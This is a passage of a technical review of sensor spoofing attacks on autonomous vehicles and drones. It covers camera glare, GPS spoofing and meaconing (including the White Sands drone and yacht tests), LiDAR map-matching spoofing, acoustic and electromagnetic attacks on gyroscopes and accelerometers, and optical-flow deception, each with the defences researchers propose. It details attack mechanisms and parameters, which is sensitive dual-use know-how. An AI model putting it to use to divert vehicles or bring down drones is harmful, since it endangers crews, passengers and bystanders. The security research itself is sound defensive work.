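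Only the cone darkened this much, and even it became brighter in most frames, with a median increase of 234%. The areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian never darkened severely, but glare and a dark horizontal band reduced visibility elsewhere in the image.

Under FLASH, OpenPilot's display also stopped showing a path. It had shown a green path on a clear road and a red, blocked path with an object ahead. The software may have stopped planning, or it may only have stopped displaying the plan. The researchers do not attribute the change to any particular part of OpenPilot, and they say that their experiment does not establish a failure of object detection, sensor fusion, planning or vehicle control.

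The OpenPilot test also lacked the steady-light control used indoors; its comparison trials had the light switched off. Ordinary glare from a lamp 3 m away might also have removed the path from the display. The dark band could come from row-by-row readout instead of merged exposures.

Domeke and colleagues note that FLASH does not affect radar or LiDAR, which may still detect an obstacle. But those sensors cannot replace the camera for reading signs, lane markings or traffic lights, and a fusion system may keep using a corrupted image if nothing indicates a fault. The researchers also do not expect the attack to transfer directly to HDR sensors that capture bright and dark detail simultaneously, because these have no gap between exposures to exploit.

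One proposed defence is software that checks each exposure before merging it. The software compares the exposure's brightness with that of normal or recent exposures and discards the exposure if the difference is too large. In a simulation of night scenes, it rejected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median error in image brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

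The simulation used three exposures per image and always corrupted the longest one. The researchers did not test the defence inside a commercial camera or with more than one corrupted exposure. A harmless change in lighting, such as a car leaving a tunnel, might also make the defence discard a good exposure. The unoptimised prototype added 109 ms per image, while a camera that takes 30 images per second has 33 ms for each.

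## False position: satellite navigation and map matching

An attacker can falsify a machine's estimate of its position without altering its view of its surroundings. Many safety rules depend on that estimate. Some cars use it to look up speed limits on a map, and drones compare it with the boundaries of no-fly zones. Most outdoor machines get their position from satellite navigation, and many self-driving cars refine it by matching LiDAR scans to a detailed map. Researchers have falsified the results of both methods, and satellite navigation also has a long record of interference outside research.

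### How a receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a known code, along with data about its orbit and the time of transmission. The receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy until it lines up with the incoming signal. The shift shows how long the signal took to arrive, and multiplying that time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. A 1 microsecond (µs) error in the travel time causes a distance error of about 300 m.

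The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver's own clock is cheap and wrong by an unknown amount b. The distance it measures to satellite i is therefore

ρ_i = |x − s_i| + cb,

where x is the receiver's position, s_i the satellite's position and c the speed of light. The receiver has to solve for three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

A spoofer can produce a chosen false position by giving each satellite's signal the right delay. As a simplified example, suppose a receiver can move only along a straight line, with one satellite far away at each end. If both signals arrive 1 µs late, the receiver still computes the right position, but its clock estimate is off by 1 µs. If only one signal is 1 µs late, the computed position moves 150 m away from that satellite, and the clock estimate is off by 0.5 µs.

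Imitating the signals is feasible partly because they are weak. The satellites orbit at about 20,000 km, as Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology explains in ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 1 km away with a similar antenna needs only about one 400-millionth of a satellite's power to produce an equally strong signal at the receiver.

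The other reason is that civil signals are predictable. Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that civil GPS signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated, public documents specify their structure, and most of their data is easy to predict. Military GPS signals use codes that outsiders cannot predict.

### Jamming, rebroadcasting and gradual takeover

A jammed receiver computes no position at all, so the machine can switch to another source.

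Rebroadcasting, also called meaconing, makes a receiver report the position of the antenna that first picked up the genuine signals. All the signals take the same extra time to travel from the attacker's transmitter to the victim, and the receiver attributes this shared delay to its clock. If the transmitter is 600 m from the victim, the computed clock error grows by at least 2 µs, but the position looks valid. Encryption doesn't prevent the attack because the attacker doesn't need to understand or generate the code. With more elaborate equipment, an attacker could delay each satellite's signal separately to produce other positions.

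In a gradual takeover, the spoofer moves the receiver onto counterfeit signals without a visible break. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their team at the University of Texas at Austin did this. The counterfeit signals started out aligned with the genuine ones at the victim's antenna, but too weak to have any effect. The spoofer then made them slightly stronger than the genuine signals, and the receiver began tracking the counterfeits instead. From then on, the spoofer could slowly shift the counterfeits' delays, and the computed position drifted with them, without any lost signals or sudden jumps.

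A cruder spoofer first jams the receiver, so that it loses the satellites and must search for them again, and then transmits stronger false signals. This causes a gap in reception and often a sudden jump in the reported position. Shepard and colleagues considered their own method hard to develop, but estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers could build such a spoofer from scratch within a year. They thought an ordinary commercial signal simulator would be enough to disrupt a civilian drone's navigation.

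### A drone and a yacht

The Texas team tested its spoofer on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's Hornet Mini, a helicopter about 1.5 m long. It hovered automatically about 18 m above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 m away, according to Shepard and colleagues. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* gives the distance as about 1 km.

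Once the drone's receiver was following the false signals, the spoofer made the computed position drift. To correct this apparent drift, the flight controller moved the drone in the opposite direction. When the false signals indicated a climb, the drone descended. A rule checker requiring the drone to stay within a few metres of its hovering point would have detected little wrong, because the controller kept bringing the estimated position back to that point.

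The Hornet Mini measured its height with an altimeter rather than GPS, but its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height between altimeter readings. This was enough for the team to force the drone down in the last three demonstrations.

Shepard and colleagues report that they controlled the drone only briefly, with a safety pilot standing by. To steer a drone by spoofing, the operator has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its controller will react. The team found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to control it precisely.

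Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) later analysed the problem in more detail in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. They count a drone as captured if the spoofer can eventually dictate its position and velocity estimates, even if the attacker cannot fly it wherever they like. In their field test, they achieved capture and "rudimentary control", and the resulting navigation errors made the drone crash.

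The published accounts also differ on how well protected the drone was. Shepard and colleagues say it was configured as the manufacturer sold it. According to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), the manufacturer said that the drone's mode for flying without GPS was switched off. If so, the result may not apply to a drone that detects the problem and switches to such a mode.

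Later drones also carry cameras and other aids whose readings can conflict with GPS. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* (2022) tested popular models from DJI and Autel in a shielded chamber. It describes the obstacles to fully controlling a drone's movements through GPS signals alone without crashing it.

In June 2013, the Texas team spoofed a much larger vehicle, the 65 m yacht White Rose of Drachs, with its crew's consent. The yacht was in international waters about 30 miles off Italy, and the team aimed the spoofer at its two GPS antennas from on board. According to UT Austin, no alarm sounded on the bridge.

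Bhatti and Humphreys designed the false drift to look like the effect of an ocean current. The captain was steering within a corridor that extended 200 m either side of the planned course. The spoofer first moved the yacht's apparent position sideways at 0.5 m/s. As the captain corrected for this apparent drift, the yacht actually moved off course in the opposite direction. At this rate, it takes less than seven minutes to push a ship 200 m off course. The spoofer then increased the drift to 2 m/s until the yacht was 700 m off course, and after that held it on a parallel course. On the bridge, the yacht appeared to stay within its corridor throughout.

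The researchers also tested whether the ship's other instruments could have revealed the attack. They compared the GPS position with dead reckoning, which calculates a new position from the last known one using heading and speed. The yacht's speed sensor was not working, so they assumed a constant 15 knots (about 7.7 m/s). They ran their detector on the recorded data afterwards. It missed the slow stage, but in the fast stage it raised an alarm before the error reached 700 m in four of five runs, which differed only in when the checks took place.

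The slow attack succeeded because real currents cause similar discrepancies. Bhatti and Humphreys calculated the probability that a ship would exceed its permitted error before the detector raised an alarm, with the threshold set to average one false alarm a month. For the worst plausible attack, this probability was above 90% if the permitted error was 400 m or less, and about 67% at 3 km. It approached zero only at 7 km or more, so the detector would help on the open sea but not near a harbour.

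Radar measures distance and direction without GPS, so it would still have shown other ships, but it does not show rocks below the surface. Bhatti and Humphreys illustrate the danger with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 after its GPS antenna cable came loose. The navigation system switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing, and the ship ended up 31 km off course. That was an accident, and later systems show more clearly when GPS is lost, but a spoofed receiver would not trigger that warning.

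### The captured RQ-170

In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone, with only minor damage. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* reports an anonymous engineer's claim that Iran jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it head home on autopilot, and then spoofed GPS signals so that it landed in Iran instead.

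American officials rejected the claim that Iran had hijacked the drone, and one told Fox News that it was "ludicrous". They blamed a malfunction, but according to The Christian Science Monitor they could not explain how Iran had obtained the drone intact. In the newspaper's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, several American specialists said that Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles.

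One difficulty is that a military drone should navigate by encrypted signals, which a spoofer cannot easily generate. Shepard and colleagues call Iran's claims "highly questionable", but mention a conjecture that false civil signals might have worked if Iran jammed the military signals and the drone was programmed to fall back on civil GPS. Rebroadcasting the encrypted signals could also work in principle, but a simple rebroadcast would give the drone only the position of the antenna that picked them up.

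The cause of the RQ-170's loss remains disputed, and both explanations are still conjecture. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) notes that neither the CIA nor the Defense Department had explained the loss. The White Sands test made the claim somewhat more plausible by showing that GPS spoofing can capture a drone, but that drone used civil signals, hovered in a known place and was 620 m from the spoofer.

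### Interference outside research

Spoofing of civil aircraft is well established. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) estimates that it rose by 500% between January and August 2024 and affected hundreds of flights. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* reports this figure from an interview with a UNIDIR researcher. The effects include false positions on aircraft displays, which force pilots to rely on other instruments.

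It is unclear whether some of the best-known aviation incidents involved spoofing. OKO.press, a Polish news outlet, lists reports of disrupted GPS on flights carrying the British defence secretaries Grant Shapps in 2024 and John Healey in May 2026, the Spanish defence minister Margarita Robles, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. In September 2025, a Widerøe airliner broke off its landing at Vardø in Norway after losing its GPS signal, which suggests jamming. None of these accounts includes evidence of a false position.

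Both jamming and spoofing occur around the Baltic. Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said in May 2026 that the number of Russian spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad had risen from three in early 2025 to 36. According to OKO.press, analysts at the Polish Institute of International Affairs traced most of the interference to the Kaliningrad and Leningrad regions, and authorities have advised ships not to rely on satellite navigation alone. ERR News reports that more than 10% of aircraft crossing the worst-affected areas near Estonia, Finland and Kaliningrad detected interference within a day. That measure does not distinguish jamming from spoofing.

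Müürsepp attributes much of the interference near Estonia to a network of smaller jammers, reportedly mounted on mobile phone masts, each covering a radius of about 25 km. He says they are mainly meant to protect Russian sites from drones. Lithuanian analysts give the new Kaliningrad antennas a range of up to 450 km, which would take in Warsaw and all of Latvia. That figure probably applies to aircraft at high altitude, because the Earth's curvature limits how far a radio signal reaches. A transmitter 100 m up has a line of sight of about 450 km to an aircraft at an altitude of 10 km, but only about 80 km to a drone at 100 m.

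The evidence for jamming in the Strait of Hormuz is stronger than the evidence for spoofing. Gaur reports that the Middle East crisis of early 2026 brought the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record. During the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, the media reported more jamming and spoofing in the strait and in the Gulf of Aden. UNIDIR's researcher warned that this raised the risk of collisions, but Gaur does not link any particular collision to a false position.

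Nobody appears to have established why Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia have strayed into Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. ERR News raises the question but does not answer it. OKO.press says spoofing "probably" diverted them, citing The Telegraph's description of Russia jamming a drone's receiver and then supplying a stronger false signal. Russia has used the incidents to accuse the Baltic states of letting Ukraine launch drones from their territory, which those states deny.

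Jamming alone could produce the same result. A drone that loses satellite navigation may continue on its inertial sensors, whose errors grow with time, and could cross a border without receiving a false position. A malfunction or planning error is also possible. Data recorded on board might identify the cause, since a jammed receiver would show a gap, while a spoofed one would show a continuous but false track or a sudden jump.

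### Authentication and its limits

The most direct response to counterfeit signals is to make genuine ones verifiable. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues described two ways to do this. One adds a digital signature to the data the satellite transmits. The other inserts unpredictable sections into the ranging code, the pattern the receiver uses to measure the signal's arrival time. The proposals of the time would have left up to five minutes between checks of each satellite, long enough for a drone to travel far on false signals.

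Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), operational since July 2025, lets anyone with a suitable receiver check that navigation data came from Galileo. Each satellite sends its data with a short authentication code computed with a secret key, and reveals the key only when it is too late to use it for a forgery. The receiver then checks the code with the key and uses a digital signature to confirm that the key belongs to Galileo. It needs software to do this. It also needs to know the approximate time from another source, or an attacker could pass off old messages as current ones. The civil GPS signals in general use have no equivalent.

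OSNMA authenticates the data but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. A rebroadcast signal passes the check because it contains genuine data with a valid authentication code. An attacker can therefore produce a false position by rebroadcasting the satellites' signals with different delays.

Unpredictable ranging codes would make it harder to generate a false signal, but they would not stop an attacker from rebroadcasting the genuine one. The attacker would have to wait for the genuine signal, so the false one would always arrive late, and a receiver with a sufficiently good clock could notice the delay. An attacker can make the delay harder to detect by jamming the receiver first. If the receiver knows the rate of its clock to one part in 100 million, its time is uncertain by 2 µs after 200 s of jamming, which is enough to hide the delay from a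 transmitter 600 m away.

Comparing the signals received at two antennas can reveal rebroadcasting because it tests which direction the signals come from. If the antennas are a distance D apart, a signal arriving at an angle θ to the line between them travels D cos θ further to one than to the other. Satellites are spread across the sky, so this difference varies between satellites. If a single transmitter sends all the false signals, whether counterfeit or rebroadcast, the difference is the same for every supposed satellite.

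Bhatti and Humphreys considered comparing signal directions with multiple antennas one of the most promising defences for ships, where the extra size and cost matter less than on a small drone. Two antennas alone are not enough. The White Rose had two, but the spoofer affected both, and the ship's equipment did not compare the directions of the signals. An attacker with several transmitters in different places could also imitate some of the variation in direction, although coordinating them around a moving target would be much harder.

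A simpler check monitors the total power that reaches the receiver. Borowski, Isoz and colleagues did this with the automatic gain control, a circuit in most GPS receivers that adjusts amplification to the strength of the input, and tried the method on data from a live spoofing attack. An unusual change in gain suggests that someone is transmitting nearby. Shepard and colleagues caution that such a check will usually miss a spoofer whose signals are only slightly stronger than the genuine ones. In that case the genuine signals still visibly distort the false ones, but reflections from buildings cause similar distortions, especially when the receiver is moving.

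A detector can also be separate from the navigation receiver. Chip.pl describes a portable device from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that analyses the radio signals directly. It works in a moving vehicle and needs no information about which satellites should be overhead. It can reportedly detect false signals as weak as the real ones, even when only some of the satellites are spoofed. Chip.pl gives no detection or false alarm rates.

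The device warns of spoofing but does not recover the true position. After the alarm, the machine needs another way to navigate, much as if it had been jammed. Shepard and colleagues recommended that US authorities require non-recreational civilian drones heavier than 18 pounds (8 kg) to withstand or detect a set of standard spoofing attacks. They considered detection most useful when combined with a mode for flying without GPS.

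### Matching LiDAR scans to a map

A self-driving car can locate itself without satellites by comparing its LiDAR scans with a stored map, or with a map that it builds as it drives. Building the map and locating the car in it at the same time is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). In both cases, the software looks for the rotation R and the shift t that best fit the new scan to the map, usually by minimising

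Σ w_i |R p_i + t − q_i|²,

where p_i is a point in the scan, q_i the matching point on the map, and w_i the weight given to the pair. The best fit shows how far the car has moved and turned.

False points shift this fit towards a wrong position, and the error is larger when there are fewer genuine points to counter them. If N genuine points indicate the correct position, M false points indicate one a distance d away, and all points have equal weight, the estimate is wrong by Md/(N + M). With 900 genuine points, 100 false ones and a d of 1 m, the error is 10 cm. In a smooth, straight tunnel, the walls determine the car's sideways position but hardly constrain how far along it is. If only 50 genuine points constrain its position along the tunnel, the same 100 false points cause an error of 67 cm in that direction.

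In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence on surroundings with a vulnerability score. A place scores high if most of the points that fix the vehicle's position lie in one direction, where a single spoofer can alter them, and low if it has buildings all around. In simulations with a program called KISS-ICP, false walls caused an average error of 0.6 m in the lowest-scoring places and 16.7 m in the highest-scoring ones. Operators can use the score to find the parts of a route where a vehicle should not depend on LiDAR alone.

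The researchers then attacked a small ground vehicle outdoors from up to 50 m away. It carried a Velodyne VLP-32c, which has no timing randomisation or fingerprinting. They limited the sensor's range to 50 m so that the vulnerability would vary along the route. They tested three localisation programs. Two built their map during the drive, and the third, hdl_localization, used a stored one. The table shows the typical distance (root mean square) between the path estimated under attack and the normal path.

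| Localisation program | Points removed | False points injected |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's main claim, an error of at least 4.2 m for all three programs, holds only for removal. Nagata and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a car touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 m on a local road or 0.74 m on a highway, so even the smallest error in the table would matter on a road. However, the table lists errors in the estimated path, not distances that the vehicle strayed. All three programs also used LiDAR alone, without satellite navigation or inertial sensors to correct them.

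In the simulations, injecting points caused larger errors than removing them. On the real vehicle, the spoofer altered only 8 to 10 of the sensor's 32 layers when injecting points, which the researchers think explains why the results differed.

*D-SLAMSpoof*, from March 2026, extended the attack to places with many distinctive features. The earlier attack injected a curved wall at a fixed distance. Its points pulled the fit in different directions, so their effects partly cancelled out. The new attack injects flat or L-shaped walls, whose points pull in a more consistent direction, and moves them towards and away from the vehicle. Matching software usually ignores pairs of points that are more than a set distance apart. The attack had the most effect when the wall moved by about this distance between scans, because the software still accepted the false matches and the errors built up from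 scan to scan.

In simulations on recordings from a university campus, *D-SLAMSpoof* caused an error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for the fixed wall. Two of the three programs it attacked, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine LiDAR with an inertial sensor, so this sensor fusion did not prevent the errors.

The researchers also attacked a real VLP-16 indoors and report a success rate of nearly 100% against all three programs. They ran each program 100 times on each recording with different random starting values. The result shows that the programs failed consistently on the recorded attacks, but not that 100 separate physical attacks would have worked.

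An attacker can also disturb map matching without sending any signal. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) covered landmarks with black cloth that absorbs more than 95% of the LiDAR's light. The sensor correctly registers that no light came back, so this is not strictly spoofing, but it has a similar effect on the position estimate. Pulse fingerprinting offers no protection because there is no false pulse to reject.

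The attack had a modest effect on Autoware. The researchers deleted six regions from the LiDAR data at a crossroads, which caused a position error of 0.28 m, then 0.5 m when the software next matched a scan. An error of 0.5 m would be enough for the car to touch the line on a local road, but not on a highway. GPS helped to correct the car's path once it had left the area.

The physical test produced a much larger error, but under less typical conditions. It used neural networks that match one scan to another, with no GPS to correct them. Covering a single region raised the error of one network, GeoTransformer, from 0.13 m to 5.95 m for one pair of scans. Lao and colleagues had looked for a vulnerable place beforehand, so the result doesn't show how often matching would fail this badly. They suggest checking camera images for objects that are missing from the LiDAR data.

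The defence proposed in *D-SLAMSpoof*, called ISD-SLAM, compares the LiDAR position with the vehicle's own motion sensors. Inertial sensors and wheel rotation show how fast the vehicle is moving and in which direction, and false LiDAR points do not affect them. The software calculates

D = w₁E_direction + w₂E_speed,

where the two E terms measure the disagreement in direction and speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each one counts. If D exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR position and continues by dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts the matching and joins the new path to the old one.

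In simulations, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the detector caught 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. The share of correct alarms would be lower on ordinary journeys, where attacks are rare. The researchers chose the weights and threshold using simulated attacks on a different course, and they acknowledge that good values are hard to find when the route is unknown. While the LiDAR position is unavailable, the software must also estimate the distance travelled, and any error in that estimate carries into the new path until another source corrects it. The method works only if the inertial sensors are reliable.

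## False motion: inertial and optical-flow sensors

Inertial sensors can expose a false LiDAR position, but they can also be attacked. Researchers have falsified inertial readings with sound and with electromagnetic interference, and have made a drone fall out of the air. They have also spoofed the downward-facing camera that some drones use to measure their movement over the ground.

### How a moving mass becomes a reading

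The accelerometers and gyroscopes in drones and phones are usually micro-electro-mechanical systems (MEMS), which have tiny moving parts built into a chip. In a MEMS accelerometer, the moving part is a mass on springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind until the springs pull it along. If the springs have stiffness k and the mass m shifts by a distance d, the acceleration is

a = −kd/m.

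The shift changes a capacitance, which the chip converts into a voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, a low-pass filter removes fast vibrations, and a converter samples the result at regular intervals. A mass that naturally vibrates at 5,000 Hz shifts by only about 10 nanometres under an acceleration equal to gravity.

A gyroscope chip keeps a mass vibrating. When the chip turns at a rate ω, the Coriolis effect gives the mass, moving at velocity v, a sideways acceleration of −2ω × v. The gyroscope measures the resulting sideways motion to calculate the rotation rate.

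Sound is a pressure wave, so it pushes on the mass too. Most sounds hardly move it, but when a sound matches the frequency at which the mass naturally vibrates, each push adds to the last and the movement grows, an effect called resonance. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues placed an accelerometer on a vibrating platform and played sound at the sensor's resonant frequency. The sensor's output was the sum of the platform's real motion and the false motion caused by the sound. Accelerometers typically resonate at a few thousand hertz, which people can hear, while many gyroscopes resonate at about 20,000 Hz or above, which most adults can't hear.

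### How sampling slows a vibration down

Sampling can make a very fast vibration look like slow movement. This makes the vibration harder to reject, even though a drone never rocks 20,000 times per second. Suppose a converter takes 1,000 samples per second. A vibration at 20,002 Hz completes 20.002 cycles between samples, so each sample catches it 0.002 of a cycle further along than the last. The samples trace a full cycle every 500 samples, or half a second, which looks exactly like a 2 Hz vibration. A vibration at 20,000 Hz completes exactly 20 cycles between samples, so every sample catches it at the same point and the reading shifts by a constant amount.

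This effect is known as aliasing. In general, a vibration at frequency F, sampled at a rate F_s, appears at the frequency ε in

F = nF_s + ε,

where n is the whole number that makes ε as small as possible.

The low-pass filter should remove anything faster than half the sampling rate, or 500 Hz in this example, before the converter takes its samples. Trippel and colleagues found two ways this protection fails. Some filters let through part of the vibration because their cut-off is too high or too gradual. In other sensors, the strong vibration overloads the amplifier, which clips one side of the signal more than the other. This creates a constant offset, which the filter passes because it removes only fast signals. A digital filter after the converter does not help, because it cannot distinguish a false 2 Hz signal from real rocking at 2 Hz.

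Aliasing also makes the false signal hard to control. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small change Δ in the sampling rate changes the false frequency by −nΔ. In the example, if the rate drifts from 1,000 to 1,000.1 samples per second, the constant offset from the 20,000 Hz vibration becomes a 2 Hz oscillation. The converter's clock drifts as the device warms up, and an attacker outside the machine cannot measure the drift directly.

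### Disrupting an estimate or steering it

An attack disrupts a motion estimate if it causes an error the attacker cannot control. To steer the estimate, the attacker has to choose the direction of the error and sustain the error long enough to move the machine as intended.

An oscillating false signal mostly disrupts the machine. If a gyroscope reports a false rotation rate of A sin(2πεt), the software integrates it into an angle that swings by A/(πε) and returns to its starting value each cycle. With A = 1 radian per second (57° per second) and ε = 2 Hz, the estimated angle swings by about 9° and back twice a second. A constant false rate of the same size would add 57° every second.

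A multirotor drone is especially vulnerable because it has to correct its balance continuously. PX4's innermost control loop uses the IMU every 2.5 milliseconds. If the gyroscope falsely reports a roll at 1 radian per second and the controller cancels it exactly, the drone rolls the other way at that rate. After half a second, it is tilted by 29° while the state estimate still shows it as level, so a rule checker that enforces a maximum tilt would find nothing wrong. Software can use the accelerometer to correct the estimated angle, because gravity shows which way is down, but Tu and colleagues note that this correction is slow.

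A car does not need a gyroscope to stay upright. Zhang, Luo and colleagues write that ground vehicles combine IMU data with wheel-rotation data, and that self-driving cars also locate themselves by satellite navigation or by comparing sensor data with a map. A false IMU reading is therefore more likely to degrade a car's position estimate than to make the car lose control at once.

In Trippel and colleagues' tests, five automotive accelerometers from Murata resisted sound better than several models for phones and fitness devices. Sound had no effect on three of the Murata models and caused false readings of at most 0.15 g in the other two (g is the acceleration of gravity), while the phone and fitness models gave false readings above 1 g. But a model from another manufacturer, used in car alarms and hill-start assistance, reached 1.3 g.

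Cars also measure motion with magnetic sensors at the wheels. Shoukry and colleagues showed in 2013 that a magnetic device placed close to such a sensor can falsify the wheel speed used by anti-lock brakes. The false reading could also mislead a rule checker that takes the car's speed from it.

### A falling drone

Three studies provide most of the evidence on acoustic attacks. *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) is the earliest. The distances in the table are those at which the researchers observed an effect.

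| Study | Tested | Affected | Distance | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 15 gyroscope models | 7 | 10 cm | One of two drones fell in all 20 trials |
| Trippel and colleagues | 20 accelerometer models | 17 | 10 cm | Chosen false readings, from a second or two to indefinitely |
| Tu and colleagues | 25 devices, none of them a drone | 23 | Up to 7.8 m | 17 devices steered |

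Son and colleagues built two drones from parts, each with a gyroscope model that had resonated in their laboratory tests. They mounted a small loudspeaker on each drone, 10 cm above the gyroscope, and switched on the sound while the drone hovered.

The drone that fell had an STMicroelectronics L3G4200D gyroscope and ran the open-source flight software Multiwii. The sound disturbed the gyroscope's readings on all three axes. Multiwii used these readings without checking them, and its rotor commands jumped between their minimum and maximum values. The drone dropped at once and could not climb while the sound continued, although the operator kept the throttle up. In the trial that the paper describes in detail, the drone climbed normally again after the sound stopped, so the loss of control came from the false readings and not from permanent damage to the sensor.

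The rapid jumps in the readings made the effect worse because flight software of this kind calculates its correction partly from how much the gyroscope reading has changed since the last few samples. This normally prevents the drone from overshooting, but wildly fluctuating readings produce erratic corrections.

The second drone, which had an InvenSense MPU6000 gyroscope and ran ArduPilot software, kept flying normally. The sound disturbed its gyroscope only around the vertical axis. Rotation around that axis changes the direction the drone faces, which a magnetometer also measured. The drone needed its gyroscope most for the two axes that keep it level, and those readings stayed correct.

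Son and colleagues did not test the attack from farther away, but they calculated that it would work at up to about 17 cm with their loudspeaker and about 37 m with a far louder specialised source. The calculation accounts for sound spreading with distance, but not for absorption in the air or the difficulty of aiming at a flying drone. The experiment shows that sound can bring down a drone with a vulnerable gyroscope, but not that someone on the ground could do it.

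### Attempts to steer

Trippel and colleagues tried to control which false readings the accelerometers gave. They tested two samples of each model and found that both responded the same way, so an attacker could study one unit to prepare an attack on another of the same model. The sound produced fluctuating readings through aliasing in 15 models, and a constant offset by overloading the amplifier in 13, including two of the automotive models. Eleven models showed both effects.

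To demonstrate control, the researchers made several accelerometers output a signal whose graph spelled "WALNUT". Control through aliasing lasted only 1–2 seconds on the digital sensors, whose sampling was irregular, and tens of seconds on analogue sensors connected to more precise converters. Control through the overloaded amplifier lasted indefinitely, because the offset does not depend on when the converter samples the signal.

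Researchers drove a toy car forwards and backwards by playing a sound file on the phone that served as its remote control. The phone's accelerometer measured how the user tilted the phone, and the sound falsified its readings. This attack controlled the car's movement, but it did not target any sensors on the car, and the loudspeaker was in the same phone as the accelerometer.

Tu and colleagues addressed the drifting sample rate, and attacked sensors inside complete devices without opening them. They used two methods to stop the false rotation from cancelling itself out:

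- **Changing the loudness:** The sound is strong while the false rotation points in the wanted direction, and weak or silent otherwise. If the false rate peaks at A, its average is at most A/π.
- **Changing the frequency:** A small change in frequency reverses the false oscillation just as it is about to turn the wrong way. The average can then reach 2A/π, twice as much.

With the first method, the gyroscope of a stationary iPhone 5 registered 1,008° of rotation in about 25 seconds. With the second, an iPhone 7 registered 372° in the same time. The false rotation rate averaged 0.15 of its peak on the iPhone 5 and 0.58 on the iPhone 7, compared with theoretical values of 0.32 and 0.64.

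The 17 devices that the researchers could steer included phones, camera stabilisers, a small self-balancing robot and three rideable self-balancing vehicles. Four other devices malfunctioned, but the researchers could not steer them. Two more responded only slightly, and two did not respond at all. The robot reacted to sound from up to 7.8 m away, but the researchers estimated that steering works only at about a third to a half of the distance at which a device first reacts, which would be 2.6 to 3.9 m for the robot. They tested the three vehicles with the wheels off the ground and nobody on board, and one tilted only slightly.

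Gravity limited how far the attack could steer the camera stabilisers, because the software used it to correct the false angle gradually. The correction grew with the error until it cancelled the false rotation. In a simple model, a constant false rotation rate b and a correction with time constant T leave an error of bT. With b = 0.1 radians per second and T = 2 seconds, the error is 0.2 radians, or about 11°. A drone that levelled itself using this false angle would actually be tilted by 11° and would start to accelerate sideways at about 2 m/s².

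None of these three studies reports steering a drone this way. Tu and colleagues' conference slides show an experiment "trying" to make a drone tilt twice to the left and twice to the right, but give no result. These methods require the attacker to track the false signal by reading the sensor's data or watching how the machine moves. In most of the tests, the researchers watched a stationary device and adjusted the sound by hand. A flying drone, by contrast, moves away from the sound while its pilot or autopilot reacts to the attack.

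### Interference on the wiring

An attacker can also disturb the connection that carries the readings instead of the sensor's moving mass. Son and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Foo Kune and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to induce false signals in the wire between a sensor and its converter. The false heartbeat signal made their target, a cardiac implant, withhold pacing or deliver a shock.

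In 2023, Jang and colleagues applied electromagnetic interference to the digital connection between a drone's IMU and its control unit, and reported that this disabled real drones. The attack does not depend on the gyroscope's resonant frequency, and acoustic foam would not stop it.

A small disturbance on a digital connection can cause a large error. For example, a gyroscope with a range of ±500° per second might send each reading as a 16-bit signed number. If interference flips the sign bit, the reading changes by 500° per second, so a roll of 10° per second is reported as 490° per second in the other direction. This is enough to disrupt a drone's balance, but to steer the drone, an attacker would have to change particular bits in particular messages. A checksum would let the flight controller reject corrupted readings, but if it had to reject nearly all of them, it would have almost no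 gyroscope data left.

### Moving light on the ground

Many small drones carry a camera that points downwards and measures how the texture of the ground shifts between images. This measurement, called optical flow, helps a drone hold its position where satellite navigation is poor, especially indoors. If the drone flies level at height h and speed v, the texture moves across the image at

u = fv/h,

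where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 400 and h = 2 m, a drift of 0.5 m/s moves the texture by 100 pixels per second. Rotation of the drone shifts the image too, so the software uses the gyroscope to subtract that part. A gyroscope error of 0.1 radians per second therefore causes a speed error of about 0.2 m/s at a height of 2 m, and of 2 m/s at 20 m.

The calculation assumes that the texture is fixed to the ground. If someone projects a pattern that moves across the floor at speed w, a drone moving at speed v in the same direction and tracking only the pattern measures its own speed as v − w. To hover, the controller brings this value to zero, so the drone drifts with the pattern at speed w. At 0.5 m/s, it travels 5 m in ten seconds while its state estimate shows it hovering in place.

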